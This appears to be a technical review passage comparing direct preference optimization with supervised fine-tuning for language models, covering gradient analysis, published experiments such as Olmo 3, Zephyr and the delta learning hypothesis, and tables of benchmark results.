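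The result at the top of the table's range is poor because both responses are excellent and little distinguishes them, so the training loss hardly fell. The poor result for the worst answer is harder to explain. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, since these pairs produced the lowest training loss. They argue mathematically that a very wide reward gap saturates the DPO loss, but that loss contains no reward scores. A more likely reason is that the worst of several hundred answers is often abnormal, such as garbled or broken text. The model can learn to avoid such text without learning much about ordinary answers, as with the gibberish in the coding experiment.

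The effect may not be general. Yu and colleagues, in R.I.P., replaced the worst of 64 answers with a somewhat better one and saw no improvement. But the effect matters in practice for anyone who samples many answers. Llama scored 45.2 when trained on the best and worst of 5 answers but 42.0 with the best and worst of 400, although the chosen responses had improved. When Xiao and colleagues kept the worst of 5 answers as the rejected response and took the chosen one from a growing pool, scores generally rose up to 200 samples.

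### Why the push can dominate the loss

The DPO loss has no limit on how far it rewards a model for suppressing the rejected response. Write $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ for the trained model's probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and $k$ for the ratio of the same two probabilities under the reference model. The loss for one pair is then

$$L = \log\left(1 + \left(k\,\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_c}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

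and its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi_c} = -\frac{\beta w}{\pi_c}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi_r} = \frac{\beta w}{\pi_r}$$

where $w$ is again the pair's weight. The slope for the rejected response is steeper by a factor of $\pi_c/\pi_r$. As $\pi_r$ approaches zero, the weight shrinks only in proportion to $\pi_r^{\beta}$, so the rejected slope grows without limit while the chosen slope vanishes. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, conclude that DPO gradually turns into mere suppression of rejected responses.

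*Rethinking DPO* illustrates the imbalance with a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response's probability to 1 adds only log(1/0.4), or about 0.9, to its lead in log-probability. Lowering the rejected response's probability to one in a million adds 11.5, and the lead keeps growing without limit as that probability approaches zero.

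Both arguments exaggerate the imbalance for real language models. A whole response with a log-probability of −42 can still rise by 42 units. The infinite slope is also partly an artifact of treating probabilities as numbers that training can set directly. Training changes parameters, and the $1/\pi_r$ cancels in the parameter gradient, which leaves the pull and the push with the equal weights described earlier. The push outweighs the pull in practice only if the rejected response has a larger effect on the parameters than the chosen one.

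### How both probabilities can fall

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe how this happens. They call it gradient entanglement: a step that pushes one response down also moves the other, because the same parameters produce both. Let $s_c$ and $s_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, as before. For a small step with learning rate $\alpha$,

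$$\Delta\log\pi_c \approx \alpha\beta w\,(\|s_c\|^2 - s_c\cdot s_r), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_r \approx \alpha\beta w\,(s_c\cdot s_r - \|s_r\|^2)$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $\alpha\beta w\,\|s_c - s_r\|^2$, which is never negative, so the chosen response's lead grows or stays the same. But the chosen response becomes less probable whenever $s_c\cdot s_r$ is larger than $\|s_c\|^2$.

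Take an invented model with only two parameters, and let $\alpha\beta w = 0.1$:

| $s_c$ | $s_r$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 3) | +0.4 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| (2, 1) | (3, 1) | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| (3, 1) | (2, 1) | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

In the first row, the responses depend on different parameters, and DPO works as intended. In the second row, the first parameter might control formal wording, which both responses use but the rejected one uses more. The second parameter affects both equally, so DPO can favor the chosen response only by reducing formal wording, which makes both responses less probable. For example, the chosen response's log-probability falls from −42 to −42.2, and the rejected one's falls from −40 to −40.3. In the third row, the chosen response uses more formal wording, so DPO increases it and both responses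 become more probable.

Yuan and colleagues found that when they trained models to write summaries, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities rose together in Mistral 7B and fell together in Llama 3 8B. They also report that the rejected gradient is often larger, as in the second row, which would explain why the two log-probabilities so often fall together.

When the chosen response loses probability, the harm depends on which responses gain it. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls this displacement benign if similar answers gain and catastrophic if much worse ones do. In a test with one prompt and one-word answers, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In another of the paper's experiments, preference training on unsafe prompts, with refusals as the chosen responses, lowered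 Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

They trace the problem to pairs whose responses look alike to the model. Let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response. Their similarity score is

$$H_c\cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

which has the same form as the condition for the chosen response to fall. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the loss of refusals, and it worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. In this case, a rejected response did harm by being too similar to a perfectly good chosen one.

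### Does DPO still count as imitation?

DPO made the chosen responses less probable in experiments by Cai and colleagues, which would not happen if it literally imitated them. On 512 fixed prompts, their 14B student's average log-probability for the chosen responses, written by GPT-4o, fell by 7 to 11 units, whichever model supplied the rejected responses. When a 3B model supplied them, log-probability fell by 10.2 units for the chosen solutions and 63.5 for the rejected ones, yet this student was among the best at solving new problems. When the rejected responses were the student's own post-SFT answers, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell by only 6.8 units, and the student was the worst of the group.

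So the student improved while becoming less likely to write the solutions it was supposedly copying. A weaker version of the imitation claim is still possible. The student had already learned from GPT-4o's answers during SFT, and DPO may have strengthened some of their general qualities while making the exact texts less probable. Pan and colleagues' evidence that chosen quality matters fits this version, since better chosen responses would show better qualities. But the rejected responses help determine which qualities DPO strengthens, so the chosen responses can't fully explain the improvement.

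The method proposed in *Rethinking DPO*, Bounded-DPO, limits the influence of the rejected response. It replaces that response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)$$

The mixture's probability for the rejected response can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)$, however far the model suppresses that response. With λ = 0.5, suppression can widen the margin between the chosen and rejected responses by at most log 2, or about 0.69. Any further increase has to come from making the chosen response more probable.

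This changes which outcomes the loss favors. In the first section's example, two late stages of training had the same DPO margin of 2.0, although the chosen response had gained 4 units in one and lost 3 in the other. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the bounded margins are 0.47 and −0.23, so the second outcome now has a higher loss than no training, where the margin is 0.

The bound also protects the chosen response. At the start, the mixture equals the reference probability. If the loss never rises after that, the ratio of $\pi_\theta(y_c)$ to $\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r)$ never falls below its initial value, so

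$$\pi_\theta(y_c) \ge \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)} \ge (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)$$

The proof covers a dataset with a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so individual chosen responses have no such guarantee. With a single pair, the best policy gives the chosen response a probability of 1, which is also what SFT aims for. Bounding the push therefore makes DPO more like imitation. An older remedy, which adds an SFT term to the DPO loss, makes it even more so. With the common settings of β = 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1, that term pulls on the chosen response at least ten times as hard as DPO does.

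### Learning only from wrong answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes it easier to separate the effect of learning from good answers from the effect of learning from bad ones. The model samples answers, a program checks them, and training makes right answers more probable and wrong ones less so. Researchers can leave out either of these two updates.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models on 7,500 math problems, using either only wrong answers or only right ones. Training only on wrong answers raised Qwen3-4B to 94.0% on the MATH test set, compared with 93.9% for GRPO, a standard method that uses both kinds. Training only on right answers didn't improve this model. It improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the first attempt but made its answers less varied, and with more than eight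 attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than before training.

A model can learn from wrong answers alone because lowering their probability raises the probability of other answers. Zhu and colleagues show that training against a wrong answer raises the scores of the alternatives at each token in proportion to their current probabilities. If the model gives a wrong digit a probability of 0.5, the right digit 0.4 and an irrelevant word 0.1, the right digit's score rises four times as much as the irrelevant word's. The method relies on the model already giving the right answer a fairly high probability.

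*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested that limit by adding logic puzzles from SynLogic that the models could hardly solve.

| Model and test | Before training | Right and wrong answers | Wrong only | Right only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
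| Llama 3.1 8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

For Qwen in math, training on only the right answers or only the wrong ones recovered more than 90% of the gain from using both. On the puzzles, wrong answers alone produced no gain, while right answers alone recovered more than half. When a model almost never solves a puzzle, the alternatives to a wrong answer are mostly other wrong answers. Wu and colleagues also class Llama as unfamiliar with math, yet wrong answers alone recovered most of its small gain there, so familiarity doesn't fully predict when wrong answers alone are enough.

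These results apply only partly to DPO. In reinforcement learning, the wrong answers come from the model itself, and training against them helped, whereas the student's own wrong answers were the worst rejected responses in the coding study. One difference is that reinforcement learning keeps drawing new samples, so once a wrong answer becomes improbable, the model stops producing it and is no longer trained against it. DPO keeps lowering the probability of the same stored text, including whatever it shares with correct answers, for as long as the pair has any weight.

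## Does supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses do as well as DPO?

Comparisons between DPO and SFT on the chosen responses have gone both ways. In Cai and colleagues' coding study, DPO with wrong answers from smaller models beat SFT, the simpler method, for every student model. Results seem to differ across studies mostly because the models differed in how much they could still learn by imitation when the comparison began.

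### The first baselines

Rafailov and colleagues included SFT on the chosen responses in their original experiments and called it Preferred-FT. In the Reddit summarization task, a GPT-4 judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time. Preferred-FT was not significantly better than the SFT model that both methods started from. The chosen summaries were samples from a similar SFT model, so imitating them could add little. For dialogue, the researchers had no SFT model, so they made one by running Preferred-FT on Pythia 2.8B and then started DPO from it. DPO's better dialogue results therefore show what it added after the model had already learned to imitate the same chosen responses.

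Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) compared SFT and DPO more directly in *Zephyr*. They trained Mistral 7B with SFT on about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues, then trained two versions of it for one more epoch on UltraFeedback. One version used SFT on the highest-rated of four responses to each prompt. The other used DPO, with the same response as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one.

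| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| Then SFT on the chosen responses | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| Then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |
| DPO with no SFT first | 4.76 | 30.8 |

The extra SFT lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 7.1 points, with standard errors below 1.5, although Tunstall and colleagues write that it made no impact. DPO raised the win rate by only 0.4 points. Nearly all of DPO's lead over SFT on AlpacaEval therefore came from the decline under SFT, as did a little over half of its lead on MT-Bench.

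In math, the order was reversed. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B Chat to sample 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K problems, then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
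| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 |
| DPO with an added SFT term | 73.1 |

Plain DPO did worse than SFT, and running SFT before it didn't help. But DPO with an added SFT term beat SFT alone by 7.9 points when both trained on the same chosen solutions. Doubling the data for SFT raised its score only to 66.9. The wrong solutions were therefore useful when DPO included the SFT term, but not in plain DPO.

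The log-probabilities suggest why. The same model wrote most of the correct solutions and all the wrong ones, so SFT on the correct ones made the wrong ones more probable too, by nearly as much. Plain DPO made the correct solutions less probable. Only the combined loss raised the correct solutions and lowered the wrong ones. That loss is

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_c|}\,\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

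where $|y_c|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen solution and $\alpha$ is a weight, which Pang and colleagues set to 1. Dividing by length makes this SFT term much gentler than the undivided version in the previous section. For a 100-token solution, it adds 0.01 times the SFT gradient. DPO's own pull starts at 0.05 times that gradient when β is 0.1, but it fades as the margin grows and drops below 0.01 at a margin of about 2.2. The SFT term never fades, so it keeps supporting the correct solution after DPO's pull has weakened.

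### Answers or feedback from a stronger model?

In 2023, developers of open models often trained them with SFT on answers from GPT-3.5, then with DPO on preferences labeled by the stronger GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether GPT-4's answers would have been more useful than its feedback.

One study used 10% of its prompts for SFT and the rest for DPO. Each DPO pair contained one answer from the teacher that supplied the SFT data and one from the model after SFT, and a critic model picked the better one. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the critic, this pipeline beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, in some cases by more than 10 points on AlpacaEval. But SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts matched or beat the pipeline for every base model. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude gave a similar result.

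This comparison changes both the training method and the source of the answers, so it shows that better answers can replace preference training, but not that SFT matches DPO on the same answers. A further experiment comes closer to showing that. With GPT-4 as both teacher and critic, SFT on a tenth of the prompts followed by DPO on the rest was little or no better than SFT on all of them. DPO should have had an advantage, because GPT-4 also judged the final test, using the same instructions it had used to label the pairs.

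Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's answers center on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. SFT on the teacher's answers does better than preference training on pairs sampled from the student, because those pairs contain almost no good answers to reinforce. But in the real experiment every pair included a teacher's answer, so this can't be the whole explanation. The rejected responses may also matter, since most of them presumably came from the student after SFT. In Cai and colleagues' study, that was the worst source of rejected responses, and smaller students trained with it did worse than those given further SFT.

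### Different losses, different optima

SFT and DPO can also differ because they optimize for different outcomes. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a prompt that has three possible responses, only two of which appear in the data.

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| SFT optimum | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
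| One of DPO's optima | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The SFT loss reaches zero only when the chosen response has a probability of 1. The DPO loss reaches zero when the rejected response has a probability of 0, as in the similar example from *Rethinking DPO*, so the SFT optimum is only one of many DPO optima. At the DPO optimum in the table, the SFT loss has risen from its initial 1.2 to 1.6 because the chosen response has lost probability to the unseen one.

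Yin and colleagues infer that SFT is enough for goals with a verifiable best answer, such as correct code. For goals such as speed, where a better program may always exist, they expect DPO after SFT to find improvements. The example doesn't establish either conclusion. Most problems have many correct programs, so the unseen response could also be correct, and nothing in the DPO loss favors a faster unseen program.

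Their experiments support SFT more than this division. They trained six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on programming problems, using a separate set of pairs for each goal. The solutions came from human programmers and larger models. The figures below are averages over the six models. For security, the figure is the percentage of secure outputs on a separate benchmark. For the other goals, it is the percentage of 500 test problems for which at least one of five programs passed every test and met the goal.

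| Goal | Before training | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12.3 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Secure | 73.0 | 86.8 | 74.6 | 87.0 |
| Free of common style and design flaws | 10.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| Efficient | 10.5 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| Simple | 4.8 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 14.1 |

SFT beat DPO alone on all five goals. Adding DPO after SFT made almost no difference to security and lowered the average scores on the other four goals. The extra stage should have helped with efficiency, but it did so for only four of the six models, and by at most two problems out of 500. The share of correct programs that were efficient rose from 83.6% to 86.2%, but fewer programs were correct. Yin and colleagues report a clearer benefit for a sixth goal, shorter code.

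SFT on the chosen responses sometimes does about as well as DPO. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The correct label was the chosen response and the wrong label was the rejected one. Accuracy was 89.9% with SFT, 89.5% with DPO alone and 90.1% with SFT followed by DPO, from one run each.

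The near tie follows from the task. If the model gives the correct label a probability of $p$, it gives the wrong one $1-p$. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print has no reference model, so it becomes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

At β = 1 this is exactly $-\log p$, the SFT loss. The experiment used β = 0.2, which changes each example's weight but not the optimum. The rejected label adds no information, because the correct label already identifies the wrong one. In a second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, the rejected responses were the model's own attempts, which did add information. DPO gained less than 0.3 points on a 100-point measure of text overlap, about as much as the score varied between random seeds. The training set had only 131 poems, so this is weak evidence about larger datasets.

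### Olmo 3: when more imitation hurts

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known case in which DPO improved a model and SFT on the same chosen responses made it worse. The paper describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, including Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning, called a thinking trace, before it answers. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, many with traces from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

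For the next stage, the team generated pairs without a judge. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen trace for each prompt, and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. They then trained a development version of the SFT model with either more SFT on the chosen traces or DPO on the pairs.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 32B (chosen) | Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | Starting model | SFT on chosen | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.8 | 55.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
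| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 90.6 | 41.5 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 64.7 | 27.2 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 78.2 | 29.8 | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| AGI Eval (exam questions) | 90.2 | 59.2 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 71.0 | 15.2 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 80.3 | 11.2 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 90.9 | 14.8 | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
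| LiveCodeBench (code) | 89.6 | 34.4 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| IFEval | 87.4 | 62.3 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average | 83.2 | 35.1 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

SFT lowered every score, by 5.8 points on average, while DPO raised the average by 2.6. DPO's gains were in math, code, science and logic. On IFEval, where the two Qwen models' scores were closest, DPO lowered the score by 4.5 points, to slightly below the SFT model's.

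Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the chosen traces were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen traces, beat the starting model on all ten benchmarks, but a strong model's unchecked answers can still be worse targets than selected answers from another model. For parts of the SFT data, the team had kept only code that passed tests and responses that met the stated constraints. The filters they describe for the chosen traces removed unsuitable topics and mentions of other developers' models, but did not check correctness. Many of the new prompts also came from the training data of a sister model that answers without thinking traces.

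DPO also increased the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. In Cai and colleagues' coding study, by contrast, a better choice of rejected responses mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

The team then tested whether DPO's advantage remained after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning (RL), with rewards mostly from automatic checks. Each result comes from a single run that started from the released SFT model.

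| Benchmark | SFT | SFT, DPO | SFT, RL | SFT, DPO, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| AGI Eval | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
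| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Average | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |

RL reduced DPO's lead only from 2.6 points to 2.2, so it didn't make the DPO stage redundant. It did repair the loss on IFEval. Ettinger and colleagues write that the SFT model is never ahead after RL, although in this table it is narrowly ahead on ZebraLogic and IFEval. This second experiment doesn't compare DPO with imitation, because the model without DPO had no extra stage in place of DPO.

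### The same pairs in another model

In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) first tried ordinary DPO on AMD's Instella-MoE, using 150,000 of the same Olmo 3 preference pairs. Training converged but left the model worse than its SFT starting point. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to 6 of 64 specialized subnetworks. The same recipe didn't make a model without experts worse.

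The cause was a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly across the experts, which had been tuned for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. With it switched on, DPO changed the top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens. Switching it off reduced this to 5%, and DPO then raised the average over 12 benchmarks from 71.6 to 72.7. The first result was therefore not evidence about the value of the pairs. Liu and colleagues don't report an SFT run on the chosen traces, so we can't tell whether imitation would have hurt their model too.

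They also retested the released Olmo 3 models. On the 12 benchmarks that both teams used, DPO's average gain over SFT was 2.3 points in the Olmo team's tests and 0.5 in the retest. The retest also showed the drop on IFEval, from 81.9 to 77.3, and Instella-MoE's score fell by almost the same amount. The gain from these pairs is therefore less certain than the Olmo report suggests, but the loss in precise instruction-following looks real.

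### Are the comparisons fair?

An extra SFT run can do badly because its steps are too large. In *Zephyr*, the learning rate for SFT was 40 times the rate for DPO. DPO's smaller gradients don't explain why it would need a lower rate, because the optimizer, AdamW, rescales updates by the recent size of the gradient. But DPO used smaller batches and so took at least 16 times as many steps, which means the sum of SFT's step sizes was at most about 2.5 times the sum of DPO's. The difference in learning rates is larger in other recipes, such as that of Liu and colleagues, who used a rate 1,250 times as high for their main SFT stage as for DPO. Reusing such a rate for an extra SFT run could easily damage a finished model.

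Tuning can also favor DPO. The Olmo team chose DPO's learning rates and dataset sizes by looking at benchmark scores, so a fair SFT baseline would need the same search. A gentler SFT run might have avoided the 5.8-point loss, but to match DPO it would also have had to gain 2.6 points. DPO's improvement over the starting model is therefore a safer measure than its lead over an SFT model that got worse in training. By that measure, DPO's improvement on AlpacaEval in *Zephyr* is close to zero.

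The number of epochs matters most when DPO follows SFT. Feng and Yang compared nine epochs of SFT with nine epochs of SFT plus five of DPO, after trying several settings for DPO. Yin and colleagues also gave the combined method an extra stage. Both designs should favor adding DPO, so the small or negative effect they found is more convincing. The chat results from Tunstall and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues rely on the older AlpacaEval, which doesn't correct for length and can reward whichever method produces longer answers.

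Earlier SFT explains more of the pattern than any of these details. Olmo 3 had already trained on millions of similar traces, and *Zephyr*'s starting model had trained on 200,000 dialogues. SFT did well with the programming models, which had not trained on the chosen programs before, and in the AI-feedback study, where most of the GPT-4 answers were new to the models. It also did well when Pan and colleagues gave their model new prompts with the best available answers, although ordinary DPO did better.

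### When is SFT enough?

SFT is a reasonable first choice when the chosen responses are better than the model's own and the model has not yet learned from similar ones. It is also enough when the rejected response adds no information, as in tasks with only two labels. Imitation has saturated when further SFT on the chosen responses no longer improves held-out scores at any sensible learning rate, but DPO with the same responses may still improve the model, as it did for Olmo 3.

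Yin and colleagues propose making the switch automatically. Their loss is a weighted average of the two objectives,

$$L = a\,L_{\text{DPO}} + (1-a)\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $a$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen response's tokens. SFT dominates while the response is improbable, and DPO takes over as the model learns it. But this measures how well the model can reproduce the response, which is different from whether learning to reproduce it still helps. Olmo 3's extra SFT presumably made the chosen traces more probable while every benchmark score fell.

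Waiting for SFT to saturate before using rejected responses can also waste useful data. In the GSM8K experiment, SFT was still producing large gains, yet adding the rejected solutions improved the model by a further 7.9 points. A developer who already has suitable rejected responses should therefore also test a combined loss, even when SFT alone is working.

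## Can a model improve from chosen responses no better than its own?

In the Olmo 3 comparison, a stronger model wrote the chosen traces, so the student could still gain from copying them. Geng and colleagues removed that advantage. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve from pairs of weak responses, as long as one is better than the other.

Let $\mu(x, y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $M$ be the student model. The hypothesis says that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x, y_c) > \mu(x, y_r)$, that meet two conditions:

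1. **Low absolute quality.** $\mu(x, y_c)$ is no higher than $M$'s current level, so SFT on the chosen responses makes $M$ worse or at best doesn't help.
2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference training on the pairs takes $M$ beyond $\mu(x, y_c)$.

Because $M$ starts at or above the level of the chosen responses, any real improvement meets the second condition. The hypothesis claims only that such pairs exist, so it wouldn't be refuted if training on other pairs failed to improve $M$. Developers need to know which pairs work and how large the gain is.

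All of Geng and colleagues' DPO runs divide each response's gain by its length in tokens:

$$m = \beta\left[\frac{g(y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{g(y_r)}{|y_r|}\right]$$

They tried β = 5 and β = 10. For 700-token responses, a β of 5 in this formula works like 0.007 in the ordinary one, far below the usual 0.1. Training therefore only weakly constrained their models to stay close to the reference, which is the setting where DPO's optimum can go furthest past the chosen responses.

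### Pairs from older models

The first experiment used UltraFeedback, excluding all responses from models rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The highest-rated model left in the dataset was Vicuna-33B, at 1091. The students were Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, rated 1103, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, rated 1176. The experiment measured performance by average score over eight benchmarks.

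| Student | Before training | SFT on the chosen responses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The harm from SFT is much larger than the gain from DPO. For the 8B model, SFT lowered IFEval from 78.2 to 59.9 and LC-AE2 from 24.9 to 8.9. DPO added only 0.6 points to the average, and more than half of that came from IFEval. The experiment clearly shows that a model can train on weak pairs with DPO without copying their weaknesses, but it provides little evidence that the 8B model improved.

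The first condition may not hold for every pair either. GPT-4 had scored several responses to each prompt, and the chosen one was the highest-scoring response that remained. An older model's best answer can beat Llama's on a particular prompt, whatever the two models' ratings.

### A direction without a stopping point

For a cleaner test, Geng and colleagues replaced quality with a countable feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. They had Llama 3.2 3B Instruct write responses with an exact number of headings, then trained the same model on those responses. The training and test prompts asked for bold sections without saying how many.

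| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Headings written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with two or three headings lowered the model's heading count towards theirs. DPO with three-heading responses chosen over two-heading ones raised the count from 5.9 to 81.1, although no chosen response had more than three. With the labels reversed, the count fell to 1.1, lower than in any of the training responses. DPO had almost no effect when both responses had three headings, so the large changes depended on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

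The result is also a warning, because a response with 81 headings is useless. In the paper's sample output, the trained model puts nearly every word in its own bold heading. The training pairs fit the rule "more headings are better", but they fit "three headings is the right number" equally well, since no pair compared three headings with four. The DPO loss doesn't distinguish between these rules and keeps falling as the margin grows. The model learned to add headings, but the data contained no information about when to stop. Pairs with three headings in the chosen response and nine in the rejected one would have supplied it.

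The figure of 81.1 may also be near the highest the method can produce, because the researchers used a validation set to choose the training settings, presumably picking those that gave the most headings.

Overshooting is harmless for a goal like accuracy in math, since an answer can't be too correct. But length, formatting and caution are good only up to a point, and a model can't learn where that point is from pairs that all fall below it.

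### The model's own answers over a weaker model's

The next experiment used the student's own answers as the chosen responses, so none could be better than what the student already produced. The student, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, answered 50,000 prompts, always taking its most probable next token. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote the rejected responses.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Average over eight benchmarks |
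|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

DPO with the correct labels raised seven of the eight scores and lowered BigBench-Hard by 1.3 points. It scored 1.1 points higher than DPO with reversed labels, which suggests that the direction of the preference mattered. But it gained only 0.4 points over the untrained model, and the paper gives no error bars for that gain. The gain is more credible because the researchers tuned the training settings on GSM8K alone, so they didn't select for high scores on the other seven benchmarks.

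The SFT result is less informative than it looks, because SFT probably did some damage unrelated to the quality of its examples. Even DPO with the wrong labels did better than SFT on the model's own answers.

### A full recipe without strong models

Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference data for Tülu 3, a leading open model at the time. The original data came from many models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and scoring the responses with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from the next smaller model in the same family. No judge checked which response was better. Generating the new data took about 6% as much computation as the original.

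The table shows two of these datasets, with the scores of the models that wrote their chosen responses. PopQA tests recall of facts, and DROP tests reading comprehension.

| Benchmark | Student before | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Student after 1.5B over 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Student after 3B over 1.5B | Student after original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.1 | 59.7 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
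| PopQA | 29.6 | 15.4 | 29.9 | 15.7 | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 66.2 | 79.8 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| LC-AE2 | 12.2 | 7.2 | 15.8 | 17.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 44.2 | 72.5 | 64.0 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| BigBench-Hard | 69.2 | 45.9 | 70.8 | 57.6 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| DROP | 61.2 | 14.1 | 61.8 | 31.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 46.5 | 52.1 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
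| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 90.5 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
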